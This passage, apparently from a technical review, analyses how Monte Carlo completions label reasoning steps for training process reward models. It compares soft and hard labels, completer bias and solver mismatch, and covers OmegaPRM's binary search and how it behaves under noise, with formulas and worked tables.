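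Wang, Li and colleagues scored the soft labels by cross-entropy against the human labels, and these moved steadily closer as N grew, while the hard labels did not. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it favours labels that avoid 0 and 1. Still, the formulas predict this difference, because a soft label settles on q as N grows, while the false positive rate of a hard label keeps rising. In their list of limitations, they write that annotation quality increases with N, but in their own check this was true only of the soft labels.

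An accuracy of 86% on 160 steps has a 95% Wilson interval of about 80% to 91%, and the exact N at which accuracy peaks is also uncertain. The check does not show that N = 8 was a poor choice for the published dataset, because that dataset used a much smaller completer, LLemma-7B. A weaker completer succeeds less often from correct prefixes, and if it also repairs fewer errors, the best N is higher.

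Hard labels have done less well on competition problems. In *Athena*, a paper on a PRM for problems with images, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested them with N = 8 on 50 problems from the human-labelled PRM800K. The labels were 78.2% accurate with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the completer and 83.4% accurate with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports accuracies of only 61% to 67% for seven completers on a subset of the PRM800K test data, also with N = 8. Such accuracies are hard to compare across samples, because labelling every step 1 would give an accuracy equal to the sample's share of correct steps.

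### Requiring more than one success

An obvious remedy for false positives is to demand more successes. If the label is 1 only when K is at least m, then

Pr(label = 1) = Σ C(N, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to N.

The table shows the effect at N = 8. Its last column gives the chance that a solution with ten correct steps, each with p = 0.5, has at least one step labeled 0.

| Successes required | Correct prefix, p = 0.5, gets 0 | Correct prefix, p = 0.2, gets 0 | Wrong prefix, e = 0.05, gets 1 | Ten correct steps, at least one 0 |
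|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 17% | 34% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% | 6% | 30% |
| 3 | 14% | 80% | 0.6% | 79% |
| 4 | 36% | 94% | 0.04% | 99% |

For single steps with p = 0.5 and equal shares, requiring two successes instead of one reduces wrong labels from 17% to under 5%. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for trained PRMs, results got worse on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench. They used 3 million training examples with N = 8 and tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8. They recommend giving a 0 only to steps with no successes.

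The table suggests two reasons. On hard problems, many correct prefixes have low success rates, and with p = 0.2, requiring a second success raises the share of wrong labels from 25% to 28%. False negatives also accumulate over a solution, and in Zhang and colleagues' data each one marks a good step as an error and removes the correct steps that follow it. Their experiment does not separate these two effects, and it covers only one family of completers at one N. The any-success rule is far more lenient at N = 64 than at N = 8, so a threshold above one success might be useful there.

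*GenPRM* (2025), which describes a PRM that writes out its reasoning before judging a step, notes that many steps with some successes are nevertheless wrong. It instead labels a step by dividing the soft label after it by the soft label before it, on the view that a good step should be correct and also make the right answer easier to reach. If a wrong step lowers q from 0.8 to 0.1, the any-success rule still gives it a 1 57% of the time at N = 8. A relative rule would usually reject the step, because the true ratio is 0.125.

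The drawback is that the ratio contains the sampling noise of two counts. Suppose q stays at 0.6 after a step, and the rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8 (a cut-off chosen for illustration). With N = 8, this harmless step fails the test 26% of the time, while the any-success rule would label it 0 in less than 0.1% of cases.

A relative rule also needs a fallback when the earlier count is zero or there is no earlier step. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies the method to writing software tests, requires a soft label of at least 0.5 in both cases. That is strict for a hard task, where a correct first step with q = 0.3 would get a 0 about 81% of the time with eight completions.

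### Soft against hard labels in trained PRMs

Hard labels discard most of the count, but published comparisons differ on whether soft labels train better PRMs. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference, and suggested that their hard labels were already good enough. Luo and colleagues trained PRMs on both and tested them on a small set made from MATH problems. The PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the one trained on hard labels. *MM-PRM* (2025), a study of PRMs for school mathematics problems with images, also reports that soft labels did clearly better, in a best-of-16 test on 500 problems.

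Zhang and colleagues got a different result. In their first trial, the two PRMs had the same average F1 on ProcessBench, and hard labels were about one point ahead on best-of-8. A later comparison on 3 million examples again showed no significant difference. They then applied consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if a judge model and the sampled labels agree on where the first error is. The filtering left 1.5 million examples, and hard labels then did substantially better on both tests.

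| Comparison | Test | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Accuracy on steps | 70.1% | 63.3% |
| *MM-PRM* | Best-of-16, averaging step scores | 43.0% | 34.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first trial | Best-of-8, average of seven benchmarks | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first trial | ProcessBench, average F1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |

*GenPRM* cites Zhang and colleagues for the general statement that hard labels are better, but the clear advantage appeared only after filtering.

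Zhang and colleagues explain the change by saying that heavy noise hid the difference until they removed it. This may be true of their data, but Luo and colleagues and *MM-PRM* found large differences without using a judge model to clean the labels. The way the filter works suggests a more specific explanation. It compares the judge's first error with the first error in the sampled labels, which is the first step with no successes. In the solutions it keeps, the hard labels therefore agree with the judge almost by construction. The filter doesn't change the soft labels of correct steps, so a correct step with q = 0.5 still has a soft label of around 0.5, which reflects the difficulty of the remaining work. Filtering thus removes much of the error in hard labels but leaves most of the unwanted variation in soft ones.

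Zhang and colleagues make a related point, that soft labels below 1 on correct steps make those steps harder to distinguish from wrong ones. They also blame the high variance of a count from eight completions. But that variance was present before filtering, and hard labels do not always have the lower variance. At q = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard deviation is 0.18 for the soft label and 0.06 for the hard label. At q = 0.08, it is 0.10 for the soft label and 0.50 for the hard label.

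The choice of prefixes may explain why soft labels did better in other studies. At N = 8, the average hard and soft labels differ by only 0.05 when q = 0.95, but by 0.65 when q is near 0.26. Luo and colleagues and *MM-PRM* both collected their data with a tree search that branches from prefixes where some completions succeed and others fail. Luo and colleagues also dropped every question that their model answered correctly in all or none of 32 attempts. Both training sets should therefore contain many prefixes where the choice of label matters. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled ordinary sampled solutions step by step, as did Zhang and colleagues. This explanation fits all four studies, but they differ in many other ways.

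One of Luo and colleagues' results complicates this account. They trained a third PRM on pairs of alternative next steps. If the soft labels of the two steps are a and b, the first is preferred with probability (1 + a − b)/2. This PRM also learned from the fractions, but its accuracy was only 64.2%, close to that of the PRM trained on hard labels. Also, if the test set had 200 steps, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the soft labels' 6.8-point lead would be suggestive but not conclusive.

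The way a tester combines step scores can also favour one kind of label. *MM-PRM* compares six methods. When the lowest step score decides, soft labels lead only narrowly, 37.4% to 36.8%. With the other five methods, which include the average, the highest score and the product, they lead by 6 to 9 points. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula for hard labels. With N = 8, a PRM that had learned the average hard label perfectly would give 0.98 to a prefix with q = 0.4 and more than 0.9999 to one with q = 0.8. Small prediction errors would hide the difference. The hard label still varies a lot among poor prefixes, which determine the lowest score. *Math-Shepherd*, which found no difference, also uses the lowest score.

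Zhang and colleagues, however, multiply the scores, and in their first trial hard labels did slightly better. Multiplying success rates penalises long solutions. If every step scores 0.6, the product is 0.08 for five steps and 0.006 for ten. Hard-label scores close to 1 largely avoid this penalty. Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that the last step's score is a better summary for PRMs trained on sampled labels, because each score already estimates the chance of eventual success.

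A similar problem affects tests that look for the first error. If the cut-off is 0.5, a PRM that predicts soft labels perfectly rejects every prefix with q below 0.5, including correct steps on hard problems. One that predicts hard labels perfectly, with N = 8, rejects only those with q below 0.083. A fair comparison needs a separately chosen cut-off for each PRM and the same loss function for both. In their first trial, Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels and mean squared error for soft labels, so both the labels and the loss function differed.

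Ding and colleagues used hard labels for most steps, but soft labels from d steps before the first 0 onwards. Setting d to zero makes all the labels hard, and setting it to the length of the solution makes them all soft in solutions that contain a 0. Both extremes did worse than d = 2. This makes sense if the meaning of a low count depends on where the step is. Just before the first 0, a few successes may well come from completions that recovered from an earlier error, and a soft label preserves that uncertainty. Much earlier, a count below N more often reflects the difficulty of the problem, and using a hard label keeps that difficulty from lowering the step's label.

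## Errors that more completions do not remove

A soft label can misjudge a step even when it matches the success rate q exactly. Let c stand for the correctness of a prefix, 1 if every step so far is right and 0 if any step is wrong. The gap between the soft label and c has two parts:

K/N − c = (K/N − q) + (q − c).

The first part is the sampling error, which averages to zero over repeated sampling and shrinks as N grows. The second part, the *completer bias*, does not contain N, so more completions do not change it.

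Since the sampling error averages zero, the two parts add separately to the mean squared error of the label:

mean squared error = q(1 − q)/N + (q − c)².

For a correct prefix with q = 0.5 and N = 8, the sampling term is 0.031 and the bias term is 0.25. Raising N to 64 lowers the total from 0.281 to 0.254, and no number of completions can bring it below 0.25.

The two terms are equal when N = q/(1 − q) for a correct prefix, or N = (1 − q)/q for a wrong one. With eight completions, the bias term is larger for any correct prefix with q below 0.89 and any wrong prefix with q above 0.11.

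Hard labels have a different limit: as shown earlier, they approach 1 wherever q is above zero, whether or not the prefix is correct.

### Correctness without a completer

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness without reference to any completer. A step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so a prefix stays wrong after its first wrong step. The success rate, however, can recover, for example when the next step corrects the mistake, and it varies between completers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* criticizes sampled labels for this variation, arguing that correctness is intrinsic to the reasoning and should not depend on the choice of model.

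Zhang and colleagues describe the same difference as one between a PRM and a value model. In their terms, a PRM evaluates a step that has already been written. A value model, a term from reinforcement learning, predicts how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer. Training a PRM on sampled labels brings this kind of prediction into a model meant to evaluate steps.

A better completer would not necessarily close the gap. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an optimal solver that can finish the problem from any logically valid point. Its success rate would be 1 for a prefix without mistakes and 0 after a mistake that leads to a wrong final answer. Ding and colleagues likewise take the success rate of an imagined "golden" annotator as the true label. But to match c, such a solver would have to make no errors and never correct an existing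 one. Real models that are better at avoiding errors are probably also better at correcting them.

Even with this solver, a step's label depends on the steps before it. In the baker's example, the solver's success rate after the last step is 0, although the multiplication in that step, 14 × 3 = 42, is right. Defining correctness for the whole prefix avoids this particular disagreement.

### Four ways the success rate goes wrong

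A weak completer often fails even from a correct prefix. Suppose four steps remain after a correct prefix and the completer gets each one right with probability 0.7. Its success rate is 0.7⁴ = 0.24. A completer with a probability of 0.95 per step has a success rate of 0.81 from the same prefix.

The noise-aware paper illustrates this problem with the subtraction 2121₃ − 212₃ in base 3. A PRM trained on sampled labels gave 90.8 out of 100 to the conversion of the first number, but only 40.3 to the equally correct conversion of 212₃ to 23. The researchers attribute the low score to failed completions in the training data. That may be the ultimate cause, but a completer's true success rate would rarely fall so far after a routine correct step that leaves less work to do, so prediction error in the PRM is at least as likely an explanation.

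Strong completers produce the opposite error by repairing mistakes. In another of the paper's cases, the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly reaches 3 × 7 × 481 and then treats 481 as prime. A completion that checks this finds that 481 = 13 × 37 and reaches the right sum, 3 + 37 = 40, so its success counts in favour of the wrong step. The PRM trained on sampled labels gave that step 88.9. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* also lists later self-correction as a common reason why a prefix with very few successful completions gets a positive label.

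Flawed reasoning can also reach the right answer without being corrected. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Every later step can then be sound, and q can be close to 1. The ProcessBench annotators found that 521 of 3,400 solutions had a correct final answer and at least one wrong step. Ding and colleagues list such solutions among the cases that sampling cannot handle. If the completer could have generated such a solution, every prefix of that solution has a success rate above zero, so with enough completions every step gets a hard label of 1.

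Some kinds of mistake may escape in this way more often than others. Ding and colleagues' trained PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, compared with 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. Unlike a wrong number, which usually changes the final answer, an unjustified inference may leave it unchanged. The samples are too small to establish the difference, and the result concerns the trained PRM, not the labels.

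Finally, the problem may be so easy or so hard that the steps barely affect q. On a very easy problem, a capable completer might succeed 98% of the time after a correct step and 95% of the time after a wrong one. By the earlier formula for comparing two prefixes, telling these rates apart would take nearly 600 completions from each prefix. Even then, the wrong step would have a soft label of 0.95. On an Olympiad problem, a weak completer might fail from every prefix, right or wrong. Ding and colleagues conclude that labels are most useful when the completer's ability suits the difficulty of the problem.

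### Where the errors fall on ProcessBench

Ding and colleagues tested how these biases show up in practice with four completers: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. For each solution in ProcessBench, they sampled eight completions per step and took the first step with no successful completions as the predicted error. They compared its position with that of the first error marked by the human annotators.

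The completer has under-estimated the correctness of the steps if the predicted error comes before the true one, or if any step in a fully correct solution is labelled zero. It has over-estimated correctness if the predicted error comes after the true one, or if no step is labelled zero in a solution that contains an error. For example, if the true error is in step 4, a first zero at step 2 is an under-estimate and a first zero at step 5 is an over-estimate.

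The researchers also sampled 16 complete answers to each question and calculated the share that were right. This share, which they call the completer's self-confidence, is an estimate of q before any steps have been written. They divided the questions into low (up to 0.25), medium, and high (0.75 or more) bands. With 16 samples the standard error can be as large as 0.125, so some questions near the boundaries will be in the wrong band.

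Under-estimates were concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved, as we would expect from a model that cannot finish a difficult solution even with a correct start. With the more capable Qwen model, over-estimates were concentrated on questions it usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its stronger ability to correct errors. With Llama, over-estimates were spread more evenly.

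Most solutions with an exactly correct label were also on questions that the completer usually solved, and a smaller proportion of the labels on those questions were noisy. This is consistent with the Qwen result, because a large group of questions can contain most of the over-estimates and still have a low error rate.

Solutions that received no zeros were also less likely to contain a hidden error when the completer usually solved the question. This may be partly because other models also make fewer mistakes on easy questions, which leaves fewer errors for the completer to miss.

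On questions with high self-confidence, most misplaced labels put the first error slightly too late. Ding and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the completer can repair the first mistake but cannot recover once further errors build on it. Later steps also leave less of the solution to write, and so less room for a repair.

Ding and colleagues report noise ratios for the two larger completers of 56.2% (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and 51.8% (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct). These ratios are based on exact agreement, a strict standard that treats an error flagged one step late the same as one missed entirely.

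The study used eight completions throughout, so some of its under-estimates come from unlucky sampling rather than completer bias. More completions would remove many of those but add over-estimates, and the study does not show how the total noise would change.

### Agreement with human labels on PRM800K

The noise-aware paper's comparison of hard labels with human labels shows how the errors differ between completers. The seven completers are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four specialise in mathematics and three are general-purpose.

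The largest completer is not the most accurate, and the F1 scores vary more than the accuracies. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not ProcessBench F1.

A completer's accuracy and F1 together determine how many correct steps and how many wrong steps it labels correctly. If A is the accuracy and F is the F1 for detecting wrong steps, the share of all steps that are wrong and labelled wrong is F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F)). Subtracting this from A gives the share that are correct and labelled correct. The last two columns of the table below come from this calculation.

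| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong, labelled wrong | Correct, labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% | 0.698 | 40% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% | 0.674 | 37% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 | 21% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 | 24% | 37% |
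| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 | 22% | 41% |

The calculation assumes that F1 treats wrong steps as the positive class. This is consistent with how the scores changed when the researchers stopped counting self-corrected completions as successes. That change can only turn labels of 1 into 0.

On this reading, the general-purpose models accept more correct steps than the mathematics models but catch fewer wrong ones, so changing the completer mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. Compared with the smallest mathematics model, the 32-billion-parameter model produces far fewer false negatives and far more false positives, and its overall accuracy is slightly lower.

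Self-correction accounts for part of the false positives. The researchers had a second language model read each successful completion and decide whether it explicitly revised the step in question. Counting the completions that did so as failures raised accuracy by 1 to 10 points when the judge was a 14-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 61.0% to 71.0%. No completer reached a higher accuracy, so at least 29% of the labels still disagreed with the human ones. Some of the remaining errors are failures from correct prefixes, and others may be repairs that the judge missed or flawed steps that needed no repair.

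The paper also varies the sampling budget and reports that the Monte Carlo labels still deviate markedly from the human labels at any budget. This could reflect a large completer bias or the trade-off between false negatives and false positives as N grows.

### When a different model solves the problem

Completer bias takes another form when a PRM's scores are meant to predict success. The model that wrote the completions for the training labels is often not the model whose solutions the PRM later scores. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the resulting error into two parts. Let r be the PRM's score for a prefix, q₁ the success rate of the labelling model, and q₂ that of the model now solving the problem:

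r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first part is the PRM's error in predicting the labelling model's success rate. More data and better training can reduce it. The second part is the difference between the labelling model's success rate and the solver's. If the labelling model succeeds 90% of the time from a prefix and the solver 50% of the time, a PRM that has learned the labels perfectly will score that prefix 0.4 too high for the solver.

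Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on most of VisualPRM400K-v1.1 and tested it on held-out labels from the same source. Its errors were centred near zero on MathV360K, which was also represented in the training data, but were considerably larger on Geometry3K, which the team had left out of training.

They then used a weak solver, InternVL2.5-2B, and measured its success rate with 16 completions per prefix. On average, the PRM's scores were too high on both test sets, and the bias was larger on MathVision, a benchmark outside the training data, than on held-out problems from UniGeo. These measurements show the total error r − q₂, not the mismatch alone. On UniGeo, the mismatch is probably the main cause, because the PRM had seen similar problems. On MathVision, the PRM's difficulty with unfamiliar problems may account for much of the extra bias.

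In another test, they took 1,000 prefixes from each of four benchmarks, with InternVL3-8B as the solver, and calculated the mean squared difference between the PRM's score and the measured success rate. For a standard PRM, this averaged 0.209, or a typical error of about 0.46. Scores that were too high accounted for 0.195 of the 0.209, or 93%. Sampling noise from the 16 completions can account for at most 0.016.

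It is less clear that a weak solver caused this overestimation. The training labels came from InternVL2.5 models, which are an earlier generation than the solver in this test, so the solver was not obviously weaker than they were. Unfamiliar problems could again be the cause.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that a PRM's input does not identify the solver, although success depends on it. This matters most before the first step, when the prefix is just the question for every solver. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the six solvers they tested answered between 23% and 80% of questions correctly on a single attempt. A PRM must give these questions the same average score for all six solvers, so that score is wrong by at least 28 percentage points for either the best or the worst solver.

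Park and colleagues also show that inflated scores can lower accuracy in practice. They used a PRM's score to decide how many solutions to sample per question, up to 64, aiming for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. The uncorrected scores were so high that all six solvers received only about one attempt per question on MATH500. Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest solver, reached 22.8% accuracy this way, compared with 47.6% when the PRM chose from 64 solutions.

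But most of their results come from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which the Qwen team trained on hard labels to recognise correct steps. Such a model should give a high score to a sound start on a very hard problem, even if the solver will probably fail. So some of the reported overestimation comes from the difference between correctness and success rate, not from a mismatch between models. Qiao and colleagues avoid this problem by training their PRM on soft labels. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also reports that PRMs often overestimate success.

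The weakest solvers were not always the most overestimated. On MATH500, the mean squared overestimate was 0.22 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the harder AIME problems, it was 0.19 for Llama-3.2-1B but 0.40 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The bias depends on both how often a model succeeds and how the PRM scores that model's writing.

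### The case for predicting success

Some researchers regard the success rate as the right target. Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as the success rate of the prefix that ends with it, because a search program has to score solutions before they are finished. Suppose the solver succeeds 20% of the time from a flawless prefix that leads into difficult algebra, and 60% of the time from a prefix containing a slip that it usually catches. A search for the right final answer should continue from the second prefix, even though it contains an error.

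The case is stronger for tasks where steps are actions. Opening a web page, for instance, can bring an agent closer to its goal, but it is neither true nor false. *AgentPRM* (2025) trains a PRM for language model agents to predict future success, and also considers how much progress each step makes.

Search can also work despite some bias. Park and colleagues note that ranking solutions requires only the right order, so scores that are all too high do no harm if they preserve it. But the order can change if the labelling model and the solver have different strengths. If the labelling model succeeds 90% of the time with algebra and 70% with geometry, a PRM trained on its completions will score the algebraic route higher. A solver that succeeds 30% of the time with algebra and 60% with geometry should use geometry.

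Under this definition, q − c is no longer an error, and the only remaining bias comes from using labels made by a different model. But the score can then no longer be said to measure correctness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the term PRM for both kinds of model, and chooses step correctness for its own work. Someone checking a proof or looking for the first error needs a model that scores step correctness. A slip that a solver usually repairs should get a high score in a search and a low one in a check of the reasoning, so a single score cannot be right for both.

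## Finding the first wrong step with fewer completions

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* defines correctness so that any extension of a wrong prefix is also wrong. A solution's true step labels are therefore a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, and the position of the first error, if there is one, determines every label. A 16-step solution has 17 possible label patterns, one for each position of the first error and one for no error. Finding that position can take far fewer completions than sampling from every prefix.

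*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives two practical reasons for stopping PRM800K's human labels at the first error. It made PRMs easier to compare with ORMs, since the step labels then add only the location of the mistake. It also limited the labelling work, because a person judging a solution without a known answer has to find the first mistake anyway. The resulting PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, so such labels are enough to train a good PRM, though labels after the first error might have helped further.

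### Halving the solution

For a solution with M steps and a wrong final answer, the search goes like this:

1. Sample N completions from the prefix that ends at the middle step.
2. If at least one succeeds, treat that prefix as correct and look for the error in the later half.
3. If none succeeds, treat the prefix as wrong and look in the earlier half, which includes the middle step itself.
4. Repeat with the remaining half until only one step is left.

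This takes about N log₂ M completions, while labelling every step takes NM. With N = 8, a 16-step solution needs about 32 completions instead of 128, and a 64-step solution needs about 48 instead of 512.

The comparison slightly overstates the search's advantage, because finding the first 0 doesn't require labeling every step. Ding and colleagues start at step 1 and stop at the first prefix with no successes, so they need few completions when the error comes early.

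The search also requires an error, so dataset builders use it only on solutions with wrong final answers. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a dataset of 773,000 examples made this way. It includes about 180,000 solutions with right final answers, in which the researchers marked every step as correct. Any faulty steps in those solutions became false positives.

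### OmegaPRM

The method comes from OmegaPRM, the algorithm Luo and colleagues used to produce their 1.5 million labels. OmegaPRM stores the text from its searches in a tree, whereas a single search would discard most of it. Each node is a prefix with its success fraction K/N, and each branch is a step or a run of steps. In one of the paper's examples, the search samples completions from steps 4, 6 and 7 and gets success fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0. All three prefixes become nodes, and the search identifies step 7 as the first error. The failed completions from steps 4 and 6 are new wrong solutions that later searches can start from.

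Only completions from prefixes with both successes and failures are eligible. The algorithm picks the one with the highest value of

0.5^(1 − K/N) × 0.9^(length/500) + 0.125 √V / (1 + v),

where length is in tokens, V is the total number of visits to all prefixes, and v is the number of visits to this one. The first term favours short completions from prefixes with high success fractions, and the second favours prefixes that earlier searches have rarely used. Take two 250-token completions after 50 visits in total. One comes from a prefix with K/N = 7/8 and four visits, and scores 0.87 + 0.18 = 1.05. The other comes from an unvisited prefix with K/N = 1/8, and scores 0.52 + 0.88 = 1.40, so it goes first. The process ends after 100 searches on a question, or earlier if no eligible completions remain.

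The team dropped questions solved in all or none of 32 attempts, to limit false negatives on very hard questions and false positives on very easy ones. But this filter is loose enough to keep a question solved only once in 32 attempts. If that question's early correct prefixes also have success rates near 1/32, all eight completions from any one of them will fail about 78% of the time, giving the prefix a label of 0.

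Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels with the same compute that gave 200,000 when they labelled every step, a 75-fold gain. (They trained on a random tenth of the 15 million.) Binary search can't account for much of the gain. At eight completions each, 200,000 labels take 1.6 million completions, enough for 50,000 searches of 32 completions. Each search would have to yield 300 labels to reach 15 million, but it samples from only four prefixes. They must have counted the labels or the compute in some other way, and they do not break the figure down.

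*MM-PRM*, a later project that reused the algorithm, shows no sign of such a gain. It reports about 747,000 labels from 10,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 completions per problem. If every problem had reached that limit, each label would have taken about 13 completions on average. Many problems may have stopped well short of it, but a 75-fold reduction from eight completions per label would mean only about eight completions per problem, barely enough for a single count.

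Ding and colleagues decided against tree search because each action depends on the current state of the tree, which makes the search hard to run in parallel, and because storing the nodes takes a lot of memory.

### What noise does to the search

Suppose a 16-step solution has its first error at step 7, and a completion succeeds with probability 0.3 from any correct prefix and 0.05 from any wrong one. With N = 8, a correct prefix gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94, and a wrong one gets a 0 with probability 0.95⁸ = 0.66. To end at step 7, the search needs four right answers in a row:

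| Sample after | State of the prefix | Answer needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | wrong | no success, go left | 0.66 |
| Step 4 | correct | a success, go right | 0.94 |
| Step 6 | correct | a success, go right | 0.94 |
| Step 7 | wrong | no success, go left | 0.66 |

The product is 0.39, and the search uses 32 completions. Labelling every step and taking the first 0 requires six 1s followed by a 0, which has probability 0.94⁶ × 0.66, or 0.46 before rounding the factors. Labelling every step takes 128 completions, while a scan that stops at the first 0 takes about 50 on average. The search generates about 270 steps of new text on average, and the stopping scan about 600. This difference is proportionally larger than the difference in completions because the scan samples its longest completions first.

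The two methods also make different mistakes:

| Step blamed | Binary search | First 0 in a scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (too early) | 7% | 30% |
| 7 (right) | 39% | 46% |
| 8 (one step late) | 20% | 16% |
| 9 or later | 34% | 8% |

A scan has to sample from six correct prefixes before it reaches the error, and a false negative on any of them stops it too early. The search usually samples from only two correct prefixes, so it rarely stops too early. Its weak point is the first test. If one of the eight completions from step 8 repairs the error, the search moves to steps 9 to 16, where every prefix is wrong, and never samples from the first half again. Whatever the later counts are, it ends on a step between 9 and 16 and labels steps 7 and 8 as correct.

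Which method is more accurate depends on where the error is. If the error is in step 1, the search must get a 0 from four wrong prefixes in a row, and it succeeds 19% of the time, compared with 66% for the scan. If the error is in step 16, the search succeeds 79% of the time and the scan 41%. If the error is equally likely to be in any step, the search averages 42% and the scan 45%. With 64 steps and the same success rates, the search does better, 27% to 18%, because a longer scan is more likely to hit a false negative.

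The scan's 46% is close to the 44% to 48% implied by Ding and colleagues' noise ratios for ProcessBench, although their figures include solutions with no errors.

### When the success rate recovers

Luo and colleagues derive the search assuming "no false positives or negatives", meaning that every prefix before the first error yields at least one successful completion and every prefix from the error onwards yields none. Sampling enough completions from each correct prefix would meet the first condition. Whether the second holds depends on the completer and the solution.

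Suppose step 3 of a solution contains a mistake, step 7 corrects it, and step 13 introduces a different mistake that no later step corrects. The search samples completions after step 8 and finds some that succeed. It then finds successes after step 12, none after step 14, and none after step 13, so it returns step 13. That answer is wrong even though every count fairly reflected the success rate, because the search finds one place where success turns into failure and this solution has two. A scan might have stopped at step 3.

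*Learning from the Irrecoverable* (2026) uses the same search in reinforcement learning for models that call software tools. It calls the target the first irrecoverable step, which is a more accurate name. In principle, if a completer can succeed from a late prefix and could have written the steps leading up to it, it can also succeed from every earlier prefix. But the chance of writing those particular steps may be so small that usually none of eight completions will contain them.

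Reasoning models often check their work and recover from mistakes in their long solutions. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions with right final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the solution later corrected. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fell from 98% on the first set to 88% on the second, and that of a *Math-Shepherd* PRM fell from 79% to 27%. Part of this drop is expected, because a PRM that follows the first-error convention should reject every solution with an error in it. The paper therefore changes the convention to count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

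Under that convention, the labels can switch back and forth, so no halving search can recover them. This limitation matters because a search that needs fewer completions would help most on long solutions. Yang and colleagues used roughly 23,000 A100 GPU-hours to sample eight completions per step for about a million steps.

### Convincing wrong answers and lucky counts

OmegaPRM's preference for prefixes with a high K/N also comes from Lightman and colleagues, who chose "convincing wrong-answer solutions" for their human labellers. Their current PRM scored these solutions highly, but the final answers were wrong, so it must have scored at least one step incorrectly. In a smaller experiment that used a large PRM instead of human labellers, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

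In OmegaPRM the success fraction replaces the PRM's score, and a fraction from eight completions is noisy, so selecting the prefixes with the highest fractions includes some that were merely lucky. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, prefixes with 7 successes in 8 would have an average true rate of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8, below the observed 0.875. The gap is larger when the true rates are similar. Among 20 prefixes that all have a true success rate of q = 0.6, the chance that at least one shows exactly 7 successes is 85%, and the selection rule would rank it above the rest even though their true rates are equal.

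A new search samples from prefixes further along and doesn't resample its starting prefix, so a success count that was too high by chance is never corrected. The inflated fraction stays in the tree and becomes that prefix's soft label. Chance can also keep a correct prefix's completions out of the pool for good, which happens 17% of the time when q = 0.2 because none of the completions succeed.

A starting prefix that contains an error the completer usually repairs is a more serious problem. Its high K/N reflects the completer's real success rate, but the search examines only the steps after the prefix, so it can only place the first error at a later step. Human labellers could catch such cases because they read the whole solution, but OmegaPRM uses the same completer both to choose the prefix and to label the steps that follow.

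### Making each turn more reliable

Gretta and Price (2023) study binary search with unreliable answers in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. They consider a row of coins sorted by their unknown chance of landing heads, and look for the point where that chance crosses a target. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every possible position, flips the coin at the weighted middle and adjusts the weights after each flip, so later flips can correct for a misleading one. For step labels, the coins would be prefixes and heads would be a failed completion.

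The method requires the coins to be in order, so it would not help when the success rate recovers after a drop. In the paper's experiments, it beat plain repetition (flipping each coin many times before moving on) only for rows of about 1,000 coins or more, so repetition is a sensible choice for a solution with ten or twenty steps.

But repetition fails if one success is still enough to go right. In the 16-step example, the outcome depends heavily on the rule:

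| Successes needed to go right | Total completions | Search ends at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 32 | 39% |
| 2 of 8 | 32 | 49% |
| 1 of 16 | 64 | 19% |
| 2 of 16 | 64 | 62% |
| 5 of 32 | 128 | 92% |

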